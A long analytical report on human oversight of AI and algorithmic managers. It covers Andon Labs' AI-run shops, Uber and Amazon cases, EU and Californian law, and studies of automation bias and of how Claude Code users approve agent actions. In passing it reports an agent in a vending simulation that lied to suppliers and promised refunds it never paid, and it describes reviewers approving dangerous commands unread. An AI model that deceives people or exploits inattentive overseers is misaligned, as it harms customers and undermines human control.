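Andon Labs aims to build organisations in which people no longer approve an AI manager's decisions. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." The company aims to keep these organisations safe through AI control, which is research into preventing harm from AI systems even if their aims cannot be trusted. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a platform on which other people can hand a business to AI agents, and opened a waiting list.

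Andon Labs has a good argument about scale. Its profile lists a team of eight, which could not review the daily decisions of a thousand shops. Staff would face the same overload as the purchasing manager in the earlier example, and if they had to approve every decision, they would mostly do so without knowing what they were approving.

The trials at Project Vend and Andon Market needed people for much more than approving decisions. Anthropic says that the agents in Project Vend required "a great deal of human support", partly to move goods and to get the agents out of awkward situations with customers. At Andon Market, the start-up's staff handle personnel matters and arrange workers' pay when Luna, the AI manager, cancels a shift. The start-up legally employs all the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on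 an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now."

It is harder to establish how much Luna decides alone. After 13 days of trading, Luna wrote in Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults "the Board" about broken tools and strategic doubts. SFGate's reporter wrote that humans still had to rubber-stamp any decision it made. Neither is a strong source, since a language model may describe its own independence inaccurately and a visitor sees little of how the shop is run.

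Felix, one of the shop assistants, told IEEE Spectrum, in an article quoted by Slashdot, that he almost seemed to be running the shop himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. When Luna, the AI manager, asks him to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores the request so as not to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Felix still calls Luna a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off. Other workers were far more negative, and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes a description of working under an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting".

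Felix's account suggests that some real authority had passed from Luna to the shop assistants. They could see the shop directly, while Luna depended on cameras, photographs and messages. Felix used his own judgement to correct some of Luna's mistakes without anyone at Andon Labs having to act. A company that counted only formal interventions by its managers would miss these corrections and might overestimate how well the agent managed alone.

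The trials therefore support Andon Labs' claim that human approval is hard to scale, but not its claim that AI businesses can be safe without it. Seymour Cash is the closest test so far of an AI supervisor replacing people, and it did badly. Cash ran on models from 2025, and a newer or differently trained supervisor might do better. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in these claims because it now offers a platform for running companies this way.

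### Testing the shops against the five conditions

Trials like these can show that a type of error is possible and how it comes about, but not how common it is. They also can't show whether a person would have done better, because Andon Labs did not open a comparable shop with a human manager. Publicity also affects the results. Some customers are curious visitors and reporters, and Anthropic's staff enjoyed tricking Claudius. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to market the start-up. That is too dismissive, since the company has published failures that a simple advertisement would leave out, but odd stories do attract more attention than an ordinary week's trading.

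People noticed many errors quickly because they could see them. A barista who unpacks 120 eggs knows that something is wrong. Dishonest messages are harder for staff to spot because someone has to read them. Republic World reported that in an earlier vending-machine simulation, an agent based on Claude promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

Noticing an error did not always lead to a correction. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese article on the café in November, describes a display case with no fresh food. After unsold pastries went to waste in the summer, Mona had stopped ordering them altogether. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that kept at room temperature. Rubel Ali, a barista, watched office workers and families come in at lunchtime, ask for food and leave. Customers could complain to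 Mona by telephone, but it kept repeating the opening hours. Andon Labs had meanwhile moved Mona to a newer model from OpenAI, which evidently did not solve the problem.

The company may have let this continue on purpose, since it wants to see what an AI manager does. An owner who lived off the café's income would have had to step in sooner. Either way, Ali was in much the same position as the subpostmasters who rang the Horizon helpline, though with far less at stake. He knew what was wrong, but the channel for reporting it led back to the system that had caused it.

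The errors were easier to understand than those in the older cases because the agents communicate in ordinary language, through Slack and email, and their owners can read the messages. Andon Labs could therefore describe the dismissal in detail, whereas the subpostmasters had no access to Fujitsu's records. However, the messages do not necessarily reveal why an error happened, and Hanna Petersson's explanation of the surplus orders was an informed guess.

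Anthropic and Andon Labs largely had the authority and the means to stop their AI managers. They controlled the software, and Andon Labs employed the staff and held the lease on the San Francisco shop. Andon Labs could also have closed either of its businesses for a week at little cost. A company may not have these advantages if it rents its AI manager from someone else and depends on it for income. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. At the café, the answer would probably be Andon Labs, but it would be less obvious if a restaurant owner, a platform and a model developer each controlled part of the system.

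The weakest point was operating without the agent. In June, John Torous and Jill Noorily of the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess tried to buy something at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the employee on duty could not accept cash, card or online payment because nobody had authorised staff to do so. Torous and Noorily exchanged emails for about two weeks with Luna, which sent contradictory instructions and payment links that did not work. The two mugs they ordered eventually arrived broken.

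The staff could not sell a mug because Andon Labs had given them no permission and no till, not because they had lost the skill. The company could have fixed this in an afternoon. In September, though, SFGate's reporter still had to order a can of root beer from Luna by telephone while Felix stood at the counter, and Luna replied that the shop did not sell lollipops.

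## Automated management of drivers and warehouse workers

Andon Market has a handful of staff, and people reviewed its AI manager's one recommendation to dismiss someone. Large employers use software to make or prepare decisions about thousands of workers. Using software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers is called algorithmic management. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers reported having at least one such tool, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan.

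Human managers still decide more in some functions than in others. Assigning work to drivers is almost fully automatic. The ride-hailing company Uber uses a "batched matching" system to pair drivers with passengers, and no member of staff chooses who gets a particular ride. In warehouses, software more often proposes where people should work, and a manager can change the plan.

Monitoring produces the records that the other functions depend on. Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions, describes a worker in a British Amazon warehouse whose target pace, known as the "rate", is set by an algorithm. Managers can decide what to do when her pace is low, but they cannot tell from the number alone whether she was working slowly or a broken conveyor held her up.

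Rating turns such records into a score. Uber averages its passengers' ratings. Its competitor Ola used a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile" for drivers, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Pay can also be automatic. Under Uber's "upfront pricing", managers set the method but not the payment for each ride. But companies usually say that a person makes dismissal decisions. Uber said so in court, and the judges had to decide how much of a role that person played.

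### The closed Uber accounts

An Uber driver gets all work through the company's app, so the work ends if Uber closes the driver's account. WageIndicator's *March 2021* describes the process Uber said it used to close four drivers' accounts. Software looked for signs of fraud, then employees on a risk team considered the case, and Uber closed an account only if two of them agreed. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base, to find out how Uber had reached the decisions.

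Their claim depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. People subject to such automated decisions can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved.

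Article 22 covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means. It does not apply if a person really takes part in the decision, so a company can avoid its duties by adding a reviewer. Zwenneblog (2022), a set of Dutch lecture slides on the subject, therefore stresses that the human intervention must be more than symbolic.

In March 2021 the district court accepted that Uber's two-person check was enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023, in one of three linked judgments on Uber and Ola. According to Turner (2023), a barrister who summarised the rulings, the court held that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and they significantly affected the drivers, who had lost their income from Uber.

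WageIndicator reports that the court had two main difficulties with Uber's explanation. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, and Uber failed to show what the risk team in Kraków had contributed. It gave no examples or numbers of drivers whom the team had cleared after the software flagged them. Requiring two employees to agree adds little protection if both look only at what the software has flagged, just as Project Vend's AI supervisor added little to the agent it supervised.

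The ruling also placed the burden of proof on Uber, which held the evidence. Uber had to show that its reviewers did real work, whereas subpostmasters had to show that Horizon was faulty without seeing its records. Uber argued that explaining the decisions would reveal trade secrets. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold information the drivers needed to understand the decisions.

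### A test for meaningful involvement

The law firm BDK Advokati, in *Uber judgment*, reads the decision as specifying what genuine human involvement should include. European data protection authorities had already issued guidance on Article 22, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. Together with the Amsterdam ruling, this gives a practical test with four parts:

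1. A person considers the case before the decision takes effect.
2. That person has the authority and the knowledge to reach a different result.
3. They look at the relevant evidence, including the worker's explanation, and not only at the software's output.
4. The company can prove that this happens, for example with cases in which reviewers rejected the software's finding.

The court did not set out this list, and a company that fails one part would not necessarily lose. The last part is the hardest to satisfy with a policy document alone, because it requires evidence that the reviewers have what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, as well as formal authority.

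The drivers had won a right to information, but this did not in itself reopen their accounts, and Uber was slow to provide the information. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to dismiss two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. Personnel Today reports that Uber said it had flagged the accounts because of "very specific circumstances" and that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

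In 2026 a Dutch foundation, WIE International, brought a collective claim that Uber's automatic pay-setting and ride allocation also breach Article 22. Uber could less easily point to a human reviewer for these decisions. No court has ruled on the claim, which may depend on whether the price or allocation of rides affects a driver as significantly as losing an account does. A formula that lowers every payment slightly could cost a driver a lot over a year, even though one badly paid ride hardly matters.

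### Amazon's trial of automatic reassignment

Uber's reviewers seem to have had little influence over the software, while Amazon's managers had so much that the company planned to reduce it. Business Insider reported on Amazon's system in June and July 2026, using internal documents and messages between staff.

Amazon's Full Facility Load Balancing system rechecks staffing across a warehouse about every three minutes and identifies workers who could move from a quiet area to a busy one. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the documents projected that the system would save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. That is about $28 per hour saved, so the projected benefit appears to be mostly wages that Amazon would no longer pay. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from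 hypothetical models.

At first, the software only made recommendations. Many managers ignored them, found ways around them or asked engineers to switch off parts of the software. Amazon then tested a version that enforced its decisions. Newmoney's *Amazon*, a Greek article on Business Insider's findings, reports that shortly after the trial began, a manager at one warehouse asked for the system to be turned off at once and promised to explain later. A few minutes later, a product manager replied that the team would suspend enforcement for the time being.

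El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico* reports managers' complaints that the software withdrew staff after a brief dip in the number of packages, although the work could pick up again minutes later. Managers also complained that it took people away from critical positions and left some with nothing to do while computer systems synchronised. One said that packages had to go round the warehouse several times as a result. Another asked whether the software understood that a tall, heavily built man was better at chasing packages than a small woman of 67. The comparison was crude, and managers who assign work by age or sex can break discrimination law, but the software did lack information about individual workers.

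Amazon replied that it was testing the technology at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the documents described early trials rather than how the system works now. It also said it was adjusting the software in response to employees' suggestions. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, the company said the messages reflected the experience of only a few managers.

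These replies are hard to reconcile fully with the plans in the documents, which included tighter limits on overrides in 2026 and a record of every departure from the software's recommendations. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) also describes plans for stricter enforcement. The replies and the documents could both be accurate if managers had the final say during the trial and Amazon intended to narrow it later. *Amazon Supply Chain and Logistics*, a profile of the engineer Kamnani on Amazon's own website, suggests a similar shift with a different tool. It credits Kamnani with a platform that supports labour planning at more than 100 sorting centres and is moving the organisation towards "hands-off-the-wheel" planning.

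### Whether a line manager can stop the system

The manager in Newmoney's account noticed a problem and, unlike Knight Capital's staff, had the confidence to demand a halt before explaining it. But he could not stop the system himself and depended on a product manager who was available and willing to act. This worked within minutes during a trial, when the team was presumably watching closely. It would be less dependable on a night shift with dozens of warehouses using the system.

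Overriding one recommendation is also different from stopping the system. If the software makes new recommendations every three minutes, it produces about 200 rounds in a ten-hour shift. A manager who took a minute to check each round would need more than three hours, so she would either stop checking most of them or want to turn the system off. Amazon's managers could carry on without the software because they had organised staff themselves until recently, but they may lose this skill if it makes the decisions for several years.

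Amazon has a reasonable argument for limiting overrides. According to one of its documents, nobody can properly measure an algorithm's accuracy unless people follow its decisions. If a manager changes half of the moves and the shift goes badly, it is unclear whether the software or the manager was at fault. BGR also reports that managers resisted when the software seemed to threaten their own area's productivity. A manager judged on one area has reason to keep spare workers there even if another area needs them more.

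The company could measure the software's accuracy without preventing managers from stopping it. It could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts, compare those shifts with the others, and still give each site an emergency switch. It could also record why managers intervene and check what happened next. The published accounts contain no such comparison, so they show that managers objected but not that the warehouses ran worse with the software.

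The trial also shows that control of an organisation can move between people when software takes over decisions. Amazon's senior management designs the system, and enforcing its recommendations would shift authority over warehouses from line managers to senior management. Executives could reasonably regard that as more human control, but they are further from the conveyor belt and would depend on line managers to tell them when the software is wrong. If Amazon treats each override as disobedience, managers have less reason to report errors.

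### The EU's rules for platform workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 for people who work through digital platforms. Its rules on automated systems cover these workers, including drivers, whether they are employees or self-employed. They do not cover ordinary warehouse jobs. The directive sets three main duties on human involvement.

- Platforms must oversee their automated systems and evaluate at least every two years, with workers' representatives, how individual decisions affect workers. They need enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and they may not punish these staff for doing so. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent a recurrence, which can include changing the system or ending its use.
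- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, to end the contract, or to do something equally harmful.
- Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of automated decisions. The platform must give written reasons for closing an account no later than the day the closure takes effect, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where it cannot, pay compensation.

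The protection for reviewers matters because employers can discourage overrides without forbidding them. Amazon's plan to track every departure from its software's recommendations would give cautious managers a reason to follow them. The directive is also clearer than Article 22 about account closures, because a platform cannot use the contract or the driver's consent to justify letting software decide. But a court may still have to settle, as the Amsterdam judges had to, whether the person who signed a closure really made the decision.

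Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not generally bind private companies directly, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline cannot simply enforce these duties against Uber. GDPR applies without needing a national law to put it into effect, so drivers in every member state can still rely on Article 22. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, covered in the next section, adds a separate duty of human oversight.

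### California's law on dismissal by software

California took two attempts to pass its law. The first bill, SB 7, would have covered hiring, promotion and other employment decisions as well as dismissal, and would have protected contractors. Employers would have had to warn workers 30 days before introducing a system, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements" even for businesses using harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*), and he wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked.

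He signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.

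The employer must also tell the worker, in a separate written notice, that it relied primarily on software, that a human corroborated the result, and whom to contact. If the worker asks, the employer must describe the worker's data that the system used. Employers may not retaliate against workers who use these rights. They also may not use such systems to break employment law, to infer protected characteristics such as race or religion, or to predict and punish workers' use of their legal rights.

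The law has two exemptions. A union contract can waive it if the contract does so explicitly, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. The law also does not apply where federal law or a federal contract on aircraft development, defence, national security or space makes it necessary to use a system. It does not cover contractors, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) points out, so it would not help most ride-hailing drivers. A June version of the bill, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), still covered "deactivation", the usual word for closing a driver's account.

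The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company, but courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and order temporary relief. Once it is clear that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The law does not expressly give workers a right to sue.

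| | GDPR, Article 22 | Platform Work Directive | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Anyone whose data a company processes | Platform workers, including the self-employed | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Automated management; account closures need a human decision | Discipline and dismissal |
| Human review | On request, where the contract or consent exception applies | On request, with an answer within two weeks | Before the employer uses an output it primarily relied on |

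A weakness of SB 947 is that a reviewer may be able to corroborate the software's output just by rechecking the data that produced it. The reviewer may use that data "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files or interviews. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as often absent. Her file shows that she is on legally protected leave, but a reviewer who only rereads the timecards would confirm the absences and could let the dismissal go ahead.

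The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts that this will lead to litigation. An employer might argue that its manager made the decision and only consulted the software. Unless a court examines how the manager worked, as the Amsterdam court did, the employer could avoid both the review and the notice.

### Whether review is worth its cost

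Employers have a serious argument about cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 7's treatment of contractors would burden smaller businesses, and employers must pay reviewers whether or not they find anything. Software also works faster than a manager, who could not rebalance an entire warehouse every three minutes. Uber has reason to block a driver quickly if fraud is harming passengers. Suspending the account while a person investigates would meet some of that need, but the directive requires a human to decide on suspensions too.

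Consistency is a more mixed argument for automation. Software can apply the same lateness rule to everyone, while a manager may excuse a friend. But software also repeats its mistakes, as Robodebt did with income averaging. Another argument for automation is Newsom's objection that SB 7's limits on using customer ratings could stop companies from rewarding good workers. Ratings can help with that, but they also contain customers' prejudices, which averaging does not remove.

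Workers and unions reply that a wrongly dismissed person loses an income immediately, while the employer loses little by waiting for a review. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the Californian law, argues that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". The pace of work is another concern. The majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee argued in *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) that Amazon's emphasis on speed makes its warehouses unusually dangerous. Reviewing dismissals does not address this danger, because working fast enough to meet a target can injure people who are never threatened with dismissal.

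There is some evidence that review changes outcomes, but little of it comes from controlled comparisons. The Michigan fraud findings that involved staff held up better than those MiDAS made alone. On a smaller scale, Amazon's system for handling leave broke down during the pandemic and sent out "a blizzard of job-abandonment notices", according to an investigation republished by SHRM, an association for human-resources staff. Staff scrambled to save the workers' jobs, but the investigation also found that the company had dismissed some people by mistake. Review helped because staff could see that someone had permission to be away, which the system had not taken into account.

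Uber's failure to provide figures is harder to interpret. If its reviewers had cleared many drivers, the company would have had a strong reason to tell the court. If they cleared almost none, the software may have been very accurate, or the reviewers may have confirmed whatever it flagged. An employer could find out which by having a second team investigate a random sample of flagged cases without seeing the software's conclusion, then comparing the results. SB 947 requires an employer to tell a dismissed worker that a human corroborated the decision, but not to record how often its reviewers refuse to corroborate one.

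## The EU duty of human oversight and how well human reviewers perform

The EU's AI Act regulates both whether somebody reviews an AI system's decisions and how people supervise the system. Its rules are based on the assumption that a competent person with the power to overrule a system will catch its errors. Experiments and field studies give this assumption limited support. Reviewers often accept wrong outputs, and when they overrule a system, they often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

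### What the AI Act requires

The Act's human oversight rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, covers uses such as recruitment, managing workers, credit scoring, education, border control and the courts. The second covers products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

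The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it.

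The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must also inform workers before using such a system on them.

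| Condition for correcting a system | Provider must | Deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Make monitoring possible | Monitor the system in use |
| Understand it | Enable overseers to know the system's limits and interpret its output | Train overseers and keep the logs it controls, generally for at least six months |
| Have authority to change the result | Make it possible to disregard or reverse an output | Give overseers the authority to do so |
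| Stop the system | Build in or specify a way to halt it safely | Suspend use if it presents a risk |
| Carry on without it | No duty in these articles | No duty in these articles |

Neither article requires a deployer to keep people who can do the work without the system. An organisation that has let those people go could therefore have a legal duty to suspend a system it cannot manage without.

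The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider the check disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception covers some of the cases where a second opinion matters most.

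### A delay until December 2027

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the Annex III uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. The regulation gives the reason that technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates apply whether or not the standards are finished.

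A system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are further copies of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A private employer that buys a screening tool in November 2027 could in principle use it for years without Article 14 applying, although few sellers of AI software leave a design unchanged for long.

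Employers may find the Act harder to avoid than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance looks at how much a system actually influences decisions about workers. A hiring tool can therefore count as high-risk even if a manager formally makes the final choice.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

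A provider can use the manual to warn users about automation bias, but the warning may not change what they do. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The deployer controls much of the context, such as how many cases an overseer must clear in an hour.

Regulators will also find it difficult to check whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but finding out whether an overseer would press it at the right moment takes something closer to an experiment. The paper also notes that countries including Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa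 already enforce similar but less specific requirements.

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how officials should supervise algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some stressed officials' freedom to depart from its advice, and the strictest asked for meaningful human involvement. Green concluded that most research showed people could not reliably do what any of these policies expected of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame front-line staff for its mistakes.

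### An experiment with radiologists

Green's survey predates today's AI systems, but later experiments have found similar problems, even among experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The researchers had chosen these ratings, so they controlled when the "AI" was wrong.

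The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 incorrect. The radiologists saw each X-ray and could give it any rating.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
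| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience hardly mattered when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. These radiologists would have met any reasonable standard of competence, training and authority under Article 26. The experiment does not show how often such errors happen in hospitals, where a real product would probably be wrong less often and a second doctor may read the same image.

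### Why long series of approvals work badly

People who supervise AI agents often have a simpler task than the radiologists, who had to judge each image. They approve or refuse one action after another, and a larger, more recent experiment suggests that they do it badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs programs, and in manual mode it asks for permission before it acts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

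Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. People may stop reading requests after a long run of harmless ones, which would fit this decline, although Anthropic's summary does not rule out other causes.

The study may overstate how often people approve dangerous commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment and not on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check in a product it sells. But the effect is so large that, even allowing for both, people would probably still approve most dangerous commands.

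At this catch rate, adding a second reviewer would not solve the problem. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and their misses were independent, together they would catch about 25%. The AI Act's two-person check for biometric matches may work better, because comparing two faces is more engaging than approving a line of code, but it also depends on each person looking carefully.

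### When overruling the system makes things worse

The reviewers described so far agreed with the software too readily. If a company responds by urging them to overrule the software more often, the number of errors can increase.

In yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer's overrides reduce errors only if the software was wrong in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and she overrules it in 80. If 50 of those 80 were errors, she corrects 50 and creates 30 new ones, so the total falls to 80. If only 20 were errors, she corrects 20 and creates 60 new ones, so the total rises to 140. She may therefore be a worse judge than the software overall and still improve the results, as long as most of her overrides correct an error.

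Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Across the experiments, combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. As AI systems improve, adding a human reviewer could lower the accuracy of more kinds of decision, unless organisations find better ways to combine the two.

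*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found similar results in real workplaces. It studied 15 companies that introduced a computer-scored test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, such as data entry and call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore the rating. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer. But managers who more often hired a yellow applicant while green ones were available had employees who left sooner. Green applicants whom managers passed over and hired later also stayed longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them.

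The managers might have been looking for something that length of employment does not measure, such as productivity. Where Hoffman and colleagues had data on workers' output, they found no sign that the exceptions led to better hires. They concluded that companies could improve their hiring by limiting managers' discretion.

Judges decide on more serious matters and have more training, but most did no better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined bail decisions in an American city where judges receive an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. Comparing judges is difficult because nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have misbehaved if released, so they used differences in leniency among judges who received similar cases. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode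 it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random ones.

The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seem to have made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. This suggests that human judgement can add something to a good algorithm, but that most people allowed to use their judgement add nothing.

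Both studies measure success by an outcome the software was meant to improve. A judge may be right to release a defendant because he cares for a sick child, even if he is slightly more likely to miss a hearing. The results are therefore better evidence about predictions than about whether software should make the whole decision.

### Where human authority is most useful

These findings seem to conflict with the MiDAS fraud cases in Michigan, where decisions involving staff were reversed less often. This may be because staff learned facts from claimants that the software did not have, while the hiring managers probably relied more on their own impressions of applicants. A reviewer is most likely to help if her job is to find new facts, and least likely if she forms a different opinion from the same data.

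A reviewer who decides individual cases also cannot fix a bad rule, just as tribunal rulings on individual debts did not end Robodebt. The evidence against overrides is about people departing from a system that works reasonably well on average. It is not a reason to take away people's authority to examine the system, change its rules or switch it off.

An organisation could therefore give front-line staff the right to delay a decision and add missing facts, but require them to give a reason when they reject the software's result. It could give more discretion to staff whose overrides turn out well, since Angelova and colleagues found large differences between judges. People who see results across many cases should have authority over the system's rules, because a pattern of errors is harder to see in a single file.

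Like Amazon's plan to record every override, this arrangement may discourage front-line staff from reporting faults. The people in charge of the system therefore need to treat rejected recommendations as possible evidence of a fault, even if staff turn out to be wrong in most cases.

Green would put the decision whether to use an algorithm earlier still. He proposes that a government agency should first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at hand, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and have its justification pass public review. This would be slow and costly for minor tools, but Green intends it for high-stakes decisions. His proposal would have required Australian officials to defend income averaging in public before sending any letters.

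### How users of coding agents supervise them

Many users of coding agents no longer approve every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions with the company's models to examine how supervision changes with experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions (The Decoder, 2026), and the share exceeds 40% after about 750 sessions (Blockchain News, 2026). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

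These users have moved from approving each action (being in the loop) to monitoring the agent and interrupting it when needed (being on the loop). That could be an improvement, because people can approve an action without checking it, but they usually interrupt because they have noticed something. However, users who have turned approvals off can no longer refuse an action, so some of the rise in interruptions may come from users stopping actions they would previously have refused. The figures also do not measure whether users interrupted at the right moments.

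The change could have reasons other than trust. Anthropic notes, in a text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), that Claude Code required manual approvals by default, so some users may just have been adjusting the product to their preferences as they learned how it worked. Experienced users also chose to keep using the agent, and they may have been more comfortable with it from the start.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for whole tasks. People evidently do object when they are asked about something they can judge. Plans come up less often than permission requests and are easier to compare with what the user wanted.

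By then a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. On 14 August Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so users on those plans must opt in if they want to approve each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Losing a skill after AI arrives

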